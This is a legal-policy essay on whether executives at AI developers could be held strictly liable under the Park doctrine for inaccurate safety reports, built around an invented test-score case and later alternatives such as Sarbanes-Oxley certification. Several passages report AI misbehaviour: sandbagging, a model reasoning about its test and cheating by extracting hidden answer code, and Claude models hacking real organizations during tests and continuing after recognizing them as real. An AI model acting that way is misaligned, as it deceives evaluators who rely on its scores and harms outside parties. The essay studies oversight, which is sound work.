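None of these bills was close to becoming law in the fall of 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had only one week in September to act before leaving until after the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation.

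State officials can already sue an executive without a new federal law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Dickinson Wright reports that Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, and from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. The firm says the suit uses consumer protection law, which lets states pursue companies that overstate how safe their products are. A state could therefore sue an executive over an exaggerated safety claim even if no AI statute required him to sign it, though he would not risk prison in a civil case like this.

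## The Park test applied to an inaccurate AI safety report

None of the enacted AI laws appears to make an executive liable for an inaccurate safety report, so testing the idea requires a hypothetical statute and case. Suppose Congress copied the FDCA's ban on false device reports. It would be a misdemeanor for a frontier developer to file a safety report that was false or misleading in any material respect, or for anyone to cause such a filing, even if nobody knew the report was wrong. Courts would apply the *Park* test, so an officer would be guilty if she had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so.

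### Twelve percent or 41

In the invented case, a developer tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks before releasing it. The model solves 24 of them, and the developer files a report giving a pass rate of 12 percent. Its own safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 30 percent, so the developer releases this one without them. Three months later, an engineer discovers that a software update had broken a tool the model needed for many of the tasks. With the tool repaired, the model solves 82 tasks, or 41 percent, and the developer files a correction within a week. Nobody had seen the tool's error messages, though reading a few dozen of the failed attempts would have revealed them.

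Such a fault is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic admitted that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Prosecutors must first prove that the report was false or misleading. Whether it was false depends on its wording. It was true if the developer wrote that the model "solved 24 of the 200 tasks," but false if it wrote that the model "can solve 12 percent of such tasks." A careful lawyer would insist on the first wording. Either wording would probably be misleading, since officials read a test score to learn what a model can do. The error was also material, because the developer's framework called for stronger safeguards at the model's true score.

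The head of safety is the easiest person to convict. She approves the report, can stop the developer from filing it, and could have told someone to read the failed attempts. Yabe had a similar job at Olympus, although he also admitted knowing that the law required the missing report.

The chief executive read a two-page summary and approved the release. In *Park*, Burger expected a president to keep 16 warehouses clean, though perhaps not 874 stores. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so overseeing the safety report on one of them is more like overseeing the warehouses. She could not be convicted on her title alone, but her approval of the release shows that she could have delayed it. If prosecutors also had to prove negligence, as Judge Gruender thought in the DeCoster case, they would need to show that she failed to do something a reasonable chief executive would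 have done, such as asking how her staff checked their tests.

The evaluation lead ran the test and supplied the figure, but he has no power to stop a filing. Prosecutors could argue that he had authority over the test itself. They could also charge him for his own act, since he caused the developer to file a wrong number. This second charge would have an odd result on Gruender's view, which requires negligence only when an officer answers for a subordinate's violation. The evaluation lead could be guilty because of an honest mistake even if he had been careful, while a chief executive who had been careful could not be guilty because of the same mistake.

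A director of the company would probably not be liable. He saw the summary only after the filing, and he has one vote on a board that meets a few times a year. Like Andre Engel, whom the judge acquitted in the spice importer's case, he had no authority over the problem. A director whose board had put him in charge of safety might be liable. The companies that signed the White House Accord may give directors that role when they set up their board committees.

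The prompt correction probably wouldn't be a defense for anyone, though it might persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. Acme's Baltimore warehouse was cleaner by the second inspection, but the jury still convicted Park for the conditions found at the first.

### Five changes to the facts

The table estimates how likely a conviction would be under the FDA's reading of *Park*, which does not require prosecutors to prove negligence. It leaves out the director, who would be safe from conviction in every case unless someone had told the board about the fault.

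| Facts | Chief executive | Head of safety | Evaluation lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine check would have found the fault | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Nobody could have found the fault | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| An employee had reported it to the head of safety | Likely | Very likely | Unlikely, if he was the employee |
| The model performed below its ability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
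| AI agents ran the test and wrote the report | Likely | Very likely | Unlikely, if he had no part in it |
| An outside auditor had approved the report | Likely | Very likely | Likely |

If nobody could have found the fault before the filing, the defendants could claim impossibility. Prosecutors would probably answer that whatever revealed the fault three months later would also have revealed it before the filing. The defense would be strongest if engineers had found the fault with a method that did not exist when the report was filed. Prosecutors might also revive the government's argument in the Hata case, that an officer is powerless only if even shutting down the business would not have prevented the violation. The chief executive could have canceled the release, and then no report would have been due. If a court accepted that argument, the defense would fail for anyone who could have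 canceled the release.

Suppose instead that an employee had told the head of safety about the broken tool before the filing. She would have known that the score was unreliable, and prosecutors could charge her with the existing felony of making false statements to the government. The chief executive would be in roughly the position of Starr, who should have anticipated the shortcomings of the people he relied on. If engineers could reach the chief executive only through the head of safety, she would have difficulty arguing that she had anticipated the head of safety's failure. The evaluation lead would have a good defense if he gave the warning, because he had used all the power he had.

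In another version, the tool works but the model does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because it recognizes that it is in a test. Later testers use different prompts and get 41 percent. The developer described its own test accurately, so prosecutors would have to argue that the report was misleading.

They would also have to deal with the impossibility defense. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about the evaluation environment while METR was testing it. The model cheated to score higher, which is the opposite of sandbagging. But METR worried that later models might learn to evade detection, and wrote that nobody could rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The developer's officers have that access. Officers whose staff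 never looked for sandbagging would resemble Starr, who should have expected mice to leave a plowed field, but officers whose staff tried every known method may have been powerless.

It would make little difference to an officer's liability if AI agents had run the test and written the report. This is now plausible, since Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's measured AI research work, meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction with human oversight, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In Hogan Lovells' *Strict liability in the age of AI*, the lawyer Jason Downs argues that executives could be guilty under the FDCA even if they did not know what an AI system had produced, just as the DeCosters were guilty even though they did not know their eggs were contaminated. He is probably right, because ignorance is no defense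 under *Park* whether a person or a program made the mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly treats AI as a tool for which people remain accountable, according to *Catastrophic Liability* by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025).

The change might help the evaluation lead, if he neither ran the test nor supplied the figure. But fewer people below the head of safety could notice an error, so she would have more reason to make someone check the agents' work. Even specialists sometimes skip this kind of check. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much AI had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers, and told readers that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

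An outside auditor's approval would not be a defense either. The FDCA has no general exception for people who relied on an expert, and Barry Engel was convicted even though he had used four exterminators. If prosecutors had to prove negligence, the approval would be useful evidence of care, but how useful would depend on what the auditor had done. An auditor who reran the test with the same broken tool would get the same inaccurate result of about 12 percent.

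OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions because of this review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

### Records, measurements and judgments

The invented case is easier than many real ones would be, because nobody disputes that the tool was broken. Safety reports contain records, measurements and judgments, and the offense would not work equally well for all three, because only records are clearly true or false. A record describes what the developer did, such as which tests it ran and under what conditions. A measurement is a number that testers calculate from the results. A judgment is a conclusion drawn from the evidence, such as "the risk is low."

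But people at the company may not know whether a record is true. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were supposed to find a secret hidden on a fictional network, and Anthropic's prompts told them that they had no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online without either company knowing.

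In one of the tests, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, and it kept going after recognizing that the systems were real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic made the false statement to its models, not to a regulator. But suppose a developer in the same position had told the government in May that it ran its hacking tests on machines cut off from the internet. The statement would have been false whatever anyone believed, and prosecutors could have proved it by checking how the machines were set up. The internet connection would be much like the hole in the spice importer's door. An impossibility defense would probably fail, because Anthropic named checks that could have revealed the problem sooner, such as testing every route to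 the internet beforehand and reading the logs more thoroughly. It began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

Outsiders might never have exposed the error. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Measurements are harder to call true or false, as METR's "time horizons" show. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is the time a person would need. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and fits a curve to the results:

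$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation also included, by mistake, a term that penalized steep curves. The term made the curves too flat, which raised the time horizons of the strongest models. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, as METR (2026) explained later that month.

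The old figures were therefore wrong. But METR also tried several methods that were just as reasonable as its own, and some changed the results by more than the mistake had. Fitting different curves lowered recent time horizons by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data describe a better model. The time horizon fell because the best-fitting curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks.

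The task lengths are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

If a developer had filed one of the old figures, a prosecutor could call it false because METR had corrected it. But the prosecutor could not say what the true figure was, since the corrected one also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. The size of the discrepancy would not help a jury tell an error from a legitimate choice either, because a mistake changed the result by 20 percent and a legitimate choice changed it by 40 percent.

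By June the choice of method mattered far more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

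Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest of the three figures to the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three robust. All of them came from the same test runs, so a developer could file any of them without fabricating data. A developer that filed only the lowest, without explaining how it had treated cheating, would probably mislead its readers.

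The invented case could also have produced two different scores without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the tool had worked, and the model had solved 82 of the 200 tasks but had found 58 of those answers in the test's files. Testers who count those 58 as failures would report 12 percent, and testers who count them as successes would report 41 percent.

Judgments leave even more room for disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows this judgment over three months. In August Anthropic reported that the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration.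 Anthropic's wording was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

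It would be very hard to prove to a jury that the August judgment was false. The threshold compares Anthropic's actual progress with the progress it would have made without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate for October was a factor of 2, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

A judgment can also be poorly supported without being wrong. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a survey the report relied on. This criticism is serious, but it does not show that the conclusion was false.

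A strict liability offense is a poor fit for judgments. The clearest case of a false judgment is a lie, as when the head of safety writes that the risk is low while believing that it is high. To prove the lie, prosecutors would have to show what she believed, and strict liability exists to spare them that task.

### What a workable offense would need

A legislature could avoid much of this trouble by limiting the offense to records. It could also turn many measurements into records by requiring developers to report their raw results and methods, including how many attempts they discarded and how they scored cheating. Someone with the logs can check a statement like "The model solved 24 of 200 tasks, and we counted 58 answers as cheating."

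Prosecutors would need settled test standards to go further and punish wrong measurements. In *Dotterweich*, government chemists could compare the digitalis tablets with the strength on the label, but there is no settled way to measure a model's abilities. Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledged the field's lack of standardized methods when it published its figures on how much research Claude leads.

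Prosecutors would also need developers to have preserved their records. Some developers already do this to an extent. In July, for example, Anthropic could investigate incidents from April only because it still had the transcripts. Kierans and colleagues describe stricter standards in aviation, which require documentation and traceability throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. It is unclear whether the AI laws require developers to keep complete test logs long enough to be useful in a prosecution.

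The offense would work best if the law required each developer to name an officer with the power to stop a filing. Otherwise several executives may share that power, and each can blame the others. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer's signature, but no enacted AI law appears to require one. The named officer would need to hold that power in practice, or a company could name an evaluation lead who cannot delay a release and then blame that person.

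A duty to correct errors would make some cases much easier to prove. Prosecutors could compare the date when someone at the company discovered the fault with the date it was corrected, as they did with Magellan's late malfunction reports. In the original version of the invented case, nobody would have broken this duty, because the developer filed its correction within a week. The head of safety would have broken it in the version where they ignored a warning. Device makers already have a similar duty to file supplemental reports, which Olympus neglected. State AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but a wrong test score is not itself an incident, and it is unclear whether a developer that discovers one has to correct it. A duty to correct would also not cover a developer that never looks for its mistakes, so it could not fully replace an offense of filing a false record.

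Finally, some authority would have to be able to check the reports. The European Commission can demand information and fine a company for a wrong answer, but it must first discover that the answer is wrong. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law includes no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues, who view the law more favorably, also write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois will require independent audits starting in 2028.

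METR's work at Anthropic shows how much effort checking can take. FDA inspectors spent 12 days in Acme's warehouse, whereas METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data. Even then, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A prosecutor with a subpoena could probably see the redacted evidence, but would still need experts to interpret it. Anthropic also invited METR in, but an enforcement agency would need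 the same access to developers that would rather not give it.

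## Whether strict officer liability is fair and whether it deters

Strict officer liability for AI safety reports might be unjust even if prosecutors could prove the offense, and it might not make the reports more accurate. Scholars have argued at length about whether the Park doctrine is fair, but they have offered much less evidence about its effects.

### Why officers might answer for what they did not know

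Supporters of the doctrine often begin by arguing that officers choose their positions. In *Park*, Burger conceded that the duties on officers were "perhaps onerous," but thought the public could expect this much of people who voluntarily take authority over businesses that affect its health. Chief executives are also paid very well.

An officer's choice to take the job shows at most that she had fair warning of strict liability. It doesn't make the liability fair, because people can accept a job whose terms are unfair. If a law jailed one chief executive a year by lottery, companies would still find chief executives, but the lottery would be unjust. *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), by the business ethicist Amy Sepinwall, defends the doctrine but lists consent among the failed arguments for it.

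A better argument is that officers control the systems that find errors. The head of safety at an AI company can hire a second team to repeat the tests, and the chief executive can delay a release until that team finishes, while the engineer who ran the first test can do neither. This is a good reason to punish officers who never build such systems, but a negligence rule would already do that. It is not obviously a reason to convict an officer who built a good system that missed something. Defenders could reply that jurors can't easily tell a good system from a thick compliance manual. That may be true, especially in a field as technical as AI testing, but it would mean convicting careful officers because jurors have trouble recognizing good systems.

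The argument about proof has a similar weakness. If prosecutors must prove knowledge, an executive can protect herself by not asking questions, as Magellan's chief executive allegedly did when she stopped a study. But an executive who avoids obvious questions is usually negligent, so prosecutors could usually convict her by proving negligence instead. The argument therefore supports dropping the knowledge requirement, but it doesn't justify convicting executives who did ask.

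Finally, the public cannot protect itself, as Frankfurter wrote in *Dotterweich*. Few readers of an AI safety report could repeat its tests, and a person harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model behind it. One could object that the company should be liable instead of an individual. John Hasnas argues in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (2019) that companies already face lawsuits, fines and damage to their reputations when employees break the law.

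Those pressures have limits, though, because prosecutors hesitate to seek a conviction that might destroy a large company. Sepinwall gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose collapse left most of its 28,000 employees without work. Prosecuting an executive does less harm to employees who had nothing to do with the crime.

### Blame without fault

Most of these arguments justify only a rule against negligence. But Sepinwall thinks that scholars who defend the doctrine as a negligence rule have misunderstood it, and that an executive can deserve blame for a company's crime without having done anything wrong.

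Sepinwall begins with cases of praise. In an example that Hasnas recounts, every member of a winning relay team gets a medal, however fast each of them ran. If one runner took banned drugs, all four lose their medals, even if the other three knew nothing about it. Sepinwall thinks executives are in a similar position. PepsiCo's chief executive could receive a bonus when the company met its earnings target, whether or not he had contributed much to that result. According to a popular story, a janitor at Frito-Lay, a PepsiCo subsidiary, came up with Flamin' Hot Cheetos. Sepinwall thinks Frito-Lay's president could still appropriately be praised for the product.

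*Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law* (2015) argues that an executive owes the company a commitment, which includes loyalty to the joint enterprise and a willingness to see herself as part of something larger. On this view, an executive who shares the credit for successes she did not cause should also accept blame for crimes she did not cause. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the crime was and on the strength of the commitment her position demands or the commitment she feels, whichever is greater.

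Under this theory, an executive could be guilty even if she could not have prevented the crime, or even if she joined the company after it happened. A new head of safety at an AI developer might therefore be guilty because her predecessor filed a false report.

Sepinwall makes up for this by keeping the punishment light and ruling out prison. In the mildest cases, the conviction would be the whole punishment. In the worst, the executive would also have to give the victims all her incentive pay from the period of the offense and publish an apology.

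So Sepinwall's theory does not justify the law as it stands. She would convict an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation, although *Park* gives that officer a defense. She would also rule out prison, which the FDCA allows for up to a year. The Purdue officers' pleas, which cost them $34.5 million in pay, came fairly close to the maximum punishment she would allow. The DeCosters' three months in prison went well beyond it.

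Hasnas accepts her theory for the sake of argument, but he points out that members of a team may feel blameworthy for its failures without being blameworthy. He also thinks an executive's loyalty might justify taking back what she gained from a crime, but he does not see how it justifies moral blame. The relay example seems to support him, since the innocent runners lose a prize the team did not win fairly, but nobody accuses them of doping.

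Sepinwall suspects that people who object to convicting a faultless executive are really objecting to the harsh sentence they imagine. But she wants to use criminal law because no other law expresses a society's values so powerfully. These points are hard to reconcile. If a conviction is powerful because people understand it as blame, it will hurt someone who did nothing wrong, even if the sentence is light.

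Hasnas also worries that legislators would adopt her reason for blaming executives and ignore her limits on punishment. The history of the FDCA gives him some support. Congress raised the maximum fine for the misdemeanor at least a hundredfold without requiring prosecutors to prove anything more.

### A fair chance to obey

The main moral objection to strict liability is that a criminal conviction blames the offender, and it is unfair to blame someone who could not have been expected to act differently. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that the state should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. An executive who takes every sensible precaution and still files an inaccurate report does not seem to have had that opportunity.

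Defenders can reply that the impossibility defense protects the officer. If she could have prevented the error with extraordinary care, she had a chance to obey the law, and if even that care would have failed, she should be acquitted. But Hasnas asks what extraordinary care could mean. Reasonable care already depends on the danger, so the law expects more of someone who handles explosives than of someone who handles furniture. A reasonable person takes every precaution whose benefits justify its burden, so any further care must consist of precautions that are not worth taking.

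This seems right in principle, though it assumes that a court can tell which precautions were worth taking. A prosecutor might argue that an AI developer should have run each test three times, while the developer might argue that twice was enough. Strict liability avoids this dispute because the developer bears the risk of its own choice. That is a better reason for strict liability in a lawsuit over money than in a prosecution that could give someone a criminal record.

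A different objection concerns the size of modern companies. Samuel Buell argues in *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime* (2017) that large companies exist partly to divide work among many people, and that they have to take risks to make anything useful. He imagines Clara, the chief executive of a car company, who orders a small car costing at most $15,000 and weighing at most 1,500 pounds. She then turns to trucks. Her engineers meet her limits by using a cheap fuel tank that explodes easily in collisions, and 500 people die.

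Buell thinks Clara bears serious moral responsibility but would be hard to convict fairly, because all cars involve some risk and it is unclear at what price or weight her order would have become criminal. A chief executive who sets a release date for an AI model and never asks how the testers finished in time would be in much the same position.

An offense limited to false records would avoid part of this problem. A jury would have to decide only whether the company ran the tests it described, not how much risk a model may pose. Buell also objects mostly to extending the doctrine to serious crimes such as fraud. He calls the existing misdemeanor "objectionable, if perhaps bearable."

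His argument about delegation is harder to answer. He thinks a chief executive's real duty is to delegate properly, and he doubts that anyone can say clearly what that requires. He asks whether it would be enough to hire a well-regarded safety expert and never follow up. The court in *Starr* said that an officer must anticipate the failings of the people he delegates to, which suggests that this would not be enough, but it did not settle how much checking an officer must do. A negligence rule has the same problem, since jurors would have to decide whether the executive had supervised the expert reasonably.

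Critics also say that the doctrine's consequences have become too serious for its original justification. In an influential 1933 article on public welfare offenses, the legal scholar Francis Sayre observed that crimes punishable by prison ordinarily required proof of guilty intent. Judges tolerated the exceptions partly because the penalties were small. The Purdue officers' 12-year exclusion was a substantial penalty for men near the end of their careers, even if Ginsburg was right that it was not criminal.

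The government can reply that it excluded the three men to protect its health programs. But the Federalist Society paper points out that HHS could have held a hearing on whether they were trustworthy, but relied only on their convictions. If the purpose was protection, their trustworthiness was surely the most relevant question.

A legislature could avoid this problem by not attaching an industry ban to the new offense, but it would have less control over whom employers hire. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a head of safety convicted over a false safety report might never work for any of them again.

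### The evidence on deterrence

Sepinwall says that convicting executives has an "undeniable deterrent power." To illustrate, she quotes a newspaper columnist who thought that BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster would probably never have happened if prosecutors had charged a BP executive over an earlier explosion in Texas City. Hasnas says that the claim about deterrence is empirically wrong, but he relies on economic reasoning and offers no measurements.

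There is better evidence about corporate crime in general. In *What Works?*, a meta-analysis of 58 studies, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) calculated 80 effect sizes, or estimates of how much a measure changed behavior. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, and combinations of treatments.

Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and this result was not consistent across types of study and effect size. Punishment may still have a deterrent effect that is too small for the available studies to detect.

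The underlying research also has weaknesses. The reviewers recommended that scholars define "corporate crime" more clearly and consistently. In an evidence map, 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public policy, rates its confidence in the review as "Low." The commentary *In Search of Donald Campbell* finds the review's conclusions credible despite considerable limits in the data, and suggests that more frequent inspections are particularly important.

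Officer liability is not one of the review's four categories, so the result does not show whether the Park doctrine works. The finding about regulatory policy also concerns companies, whereas the doctrine is meant to influence individuals. A fine may matter little to a company with billions in revenue, but its chief executive may be terrified of a week in jail.

The doctrine's own effect would be hard to measure. The best-known cases from 2007 to 2018 produced only twelve convictions at five companies, and the government was also using inspections, lawsuits and felony charges during those years. A fall in recorded violations after a conviction could mean that other executives had become more careful or that they had become better at hiding their mistakes. A study of AI developers would have even fewer companies to compare.

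Prosecutions may also be easy to ignore if they are rare. In 2013 Britain created a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for senior bankers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the banker was aware of the risk and that his conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect. Buell doubts that a court will ever jail anyone under this law. He suggests that the "routine and predictable visit of the inspector" might hold managers' attention better than the occasional prosecution. The review gives this idea some support, but it is still a guess that the same would be true for AI.

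### Reasons to test less and say less

Hasnas thinks strict liability could increase corporate crime. He argues that if an executive can be punished however careful she is, she has no reason to take precautions and a strong reason to hide violations.

Even under strict liability, care helps an executive if it makes a violation less likely. But she can reduce her risk either by preventing errors or by making them harder to discover, and the second may cost less. Suppose a report has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious error, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering such an error. If discovery always leads to a conviction, her risk is 2 percent. Hiring a second team to check the tests might halve the chance of an error, which would reduce her risk to 1 percent. Canceling follow-up tests that could expose an error might reduce the chance of discovery from 10 percent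 to 2 percent, which would reduce her risk to 0.4 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why inspection matters. If an independent auditor had a 50 percent chance of finding the error whatever the executive did, her risk would start at 10 percent. The second team would reduce it to 5 percent, and canceling the follow-up tests would hardly lower it. Under a negligence rule, a careful executive would have less reason to cancel the tests, because she should not be convicted if an honest error were discovered.

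Strict liability might lead AI developers to run fewer tests, at least where the law lets them choose, because each result they report is another that could be wrong. There is no direct evidence that developers would behave this way. The allegation about Magellan's study comes close, but prosecutors never had to prove it, and an executive who wants deniability is responding to rules that require knowledge rather than to strict liability. A legislature could limit the problem by requiring a minimum set of tests.

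Developers might also make vaguer statements. "We found no evidence of serious risk" is safer for the signer than an estimate of the risk's size. Companies already choose their words carefully without officer liability, as Anthropic did when it described an acceleration of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2." Nobody knows how much more careful a criminal penalty would make them. It might improve some reports, because the safest wording is sometimes an exact account of what the testers did.

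It is easier to find examples of junior people taking the blame. Buell writes that jurors in several high-profile cases thought prosecutors had made scapegoats of low-level or mid-level workers. Sepinwall wrote in 2014 that the government had charged only four individuals after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, none of them a high-level BP official. But these cases did not arise from the Park doctrine, and a strict rule might have made it easier to charge someone more senior. Under such a rule for AI, a company could choose its own defendant by appointing a "responsible officer" with an impressive title and little power.

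Capable people might also refuse safety jobs. Hasnas borrows a distinction between executives who obey the law on principle and "swashbucklers," who treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business. Strict liability takes away the defense that law-abiding executives would have under a negligence rule, which is that they took precautions. Some will therefore leave, and swashbucklers will replace them. Hasnas quotes a similar warning from 1974 by the legal scholar Stephen Schulhofer that the people most confident of avoiding harm might be especially careless.

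This is plausible, but it is still a prediction. Drug and food companies have continued to find executives since *Park*, although we can't tell whether better candidates stayed away. The effect could be larger in AI, where someone who understands the tests well enough to run a safety team could often take a research job without this risk. But some safety officers might welcome personal liability, because the risk of being prosecuted gives them a persuasive argument for delaying a release.

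The most serious danger is that officers will not correct their errors. Suppose a head of safety discovers in June that a report she filed in March was wrong. Under a strict rule, she may already have committed a misdemeanor, and correcting the report would give prosecutors evidence of it. If she stays silent, she risks a felony charge for concealing the error, but only if someone finds out.

Device companies such as Synthes and Magellan have concealed known faults when disclosure would have hurt them, but these cases do not show that the Park doctrine was the reason. A legislature could reduce the temptation to conceal faults by exempting officers who promptly correct honest errors.

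Care also prevents violations less reliably in AI than in food storage. People have long known how to keep mice out of a warehouse. Hata could have built his wire cage sooner, and the DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine. An AI executive can check that her staff ran the tests they described, but she has no method that guarantees a correct measurement of what a model can do, because researchers have not agreed on one.

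Hasnas concludes that a negligence rule suits corporate executives, relying on a court decision about a railroad car that spilled a large amount of a toxic chemical in Chicago. The judges explained that negligence rules suit dangers people can avoid by being careful, while strict liability suits dangers that remain even when people are careful, because it encourages them to move the activity, change it or do less of it. But if care often fails to prevent errors in AI measurements, the same reasoning seems to favor strict liability for those errors.

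The difficulty is that the liability would attach to the report rather than the model. If the law required a detailed report for every release, a developer could avoid the risk only by releasing fewer models, which some people would consider a benefit. If the law let the developer decide what to test and disclose, it could release as many models as before and tell the public less about them.

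## Alternatives: certification, due-diligence defenses and pay recovery

Legislatures and courts have several alternatives to *Park* for holding people responsible for a company's violations. American securities law requires executives to certify what they know and sometimes to return pay. Canadian courts acquit people who prove they were careful. British law makes a named manager at an online company responsible for trying to keep the company's answers to the regulator truthful. A recent proposal would make AI companies, but not their executives, criminally liable for harm the companies fail to prevent.

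These designs would treat the invented case quite differently. In that case, a broken tool led a developer to report a test score of 12 percent instead of 41 percent, and no one noticed.

### Certifying what one knows

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each must certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge," it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (Counsel Stack, *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*). They must also certify that they have set up internal controls and evaluated them.

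Section 906, which is part of the federal criminal code, requires a second certification (Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021)). An officer who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules commits a crime. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, according to *Failure of Corporate Officers to Certify Financial Reports*, a guide by the defense firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys. Prosecutors must prove what the officer knew, as they would have had to under SB 1047's perjury clause.

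Prosecutors failed to prove knowledge in the best-known case. In 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of all charges, including false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to an accounting fraud and testified that Scrushy knew about it. The jurors may have distrusted witnesses who hoped for lighter sentences, and one acquittal is weak evidence of how well the law works in general. But under a rule like *Park*'s, prosecutors would hardly have needed those witnesses to prove his knowledge, because the fraud and his authority over the company's accounts would have been enough to convict him.

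Nobody in the invented case would be convicted under a similar law for AI, because the chief executive and the head of safety could truthfully certify that, as far as they knew, the report was accurate. Like any rule that punishes only knowing violations, it would also give executives a reason not to learn too much.

The certification about controls is more promising. Suppose the head of safety had to certify that someone had checked the failed attempts for technical faults. She would have to ask her staff whether anyone had, and if she signed without asking, prosecutors could compare her statement with what her staff did. This would work only if the law specified the required checks. Otherwise she could truthfully certify that she had evaluated a weak set of controls and found it satisfactory.

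### Taking back pay

Under Section 304 of the same act, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or other incentive pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also repay any profit from selling its stock in that period.

The statute does not specify whose misconduct it means. In June 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two former executives of Basin Water, Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, alleging that they schemed to inflate the company's revenues. Judge Manuel Real tried the case without a jury and found them not liable on any claim, according to the SEC's *Court Finds Defendants Not Liable in Financial Fraud Case* (2014). He found that they had acted with "absolute integrity, prudence, and honesty," according to Jensen's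 lawyers, Scheper Kim & Harris.

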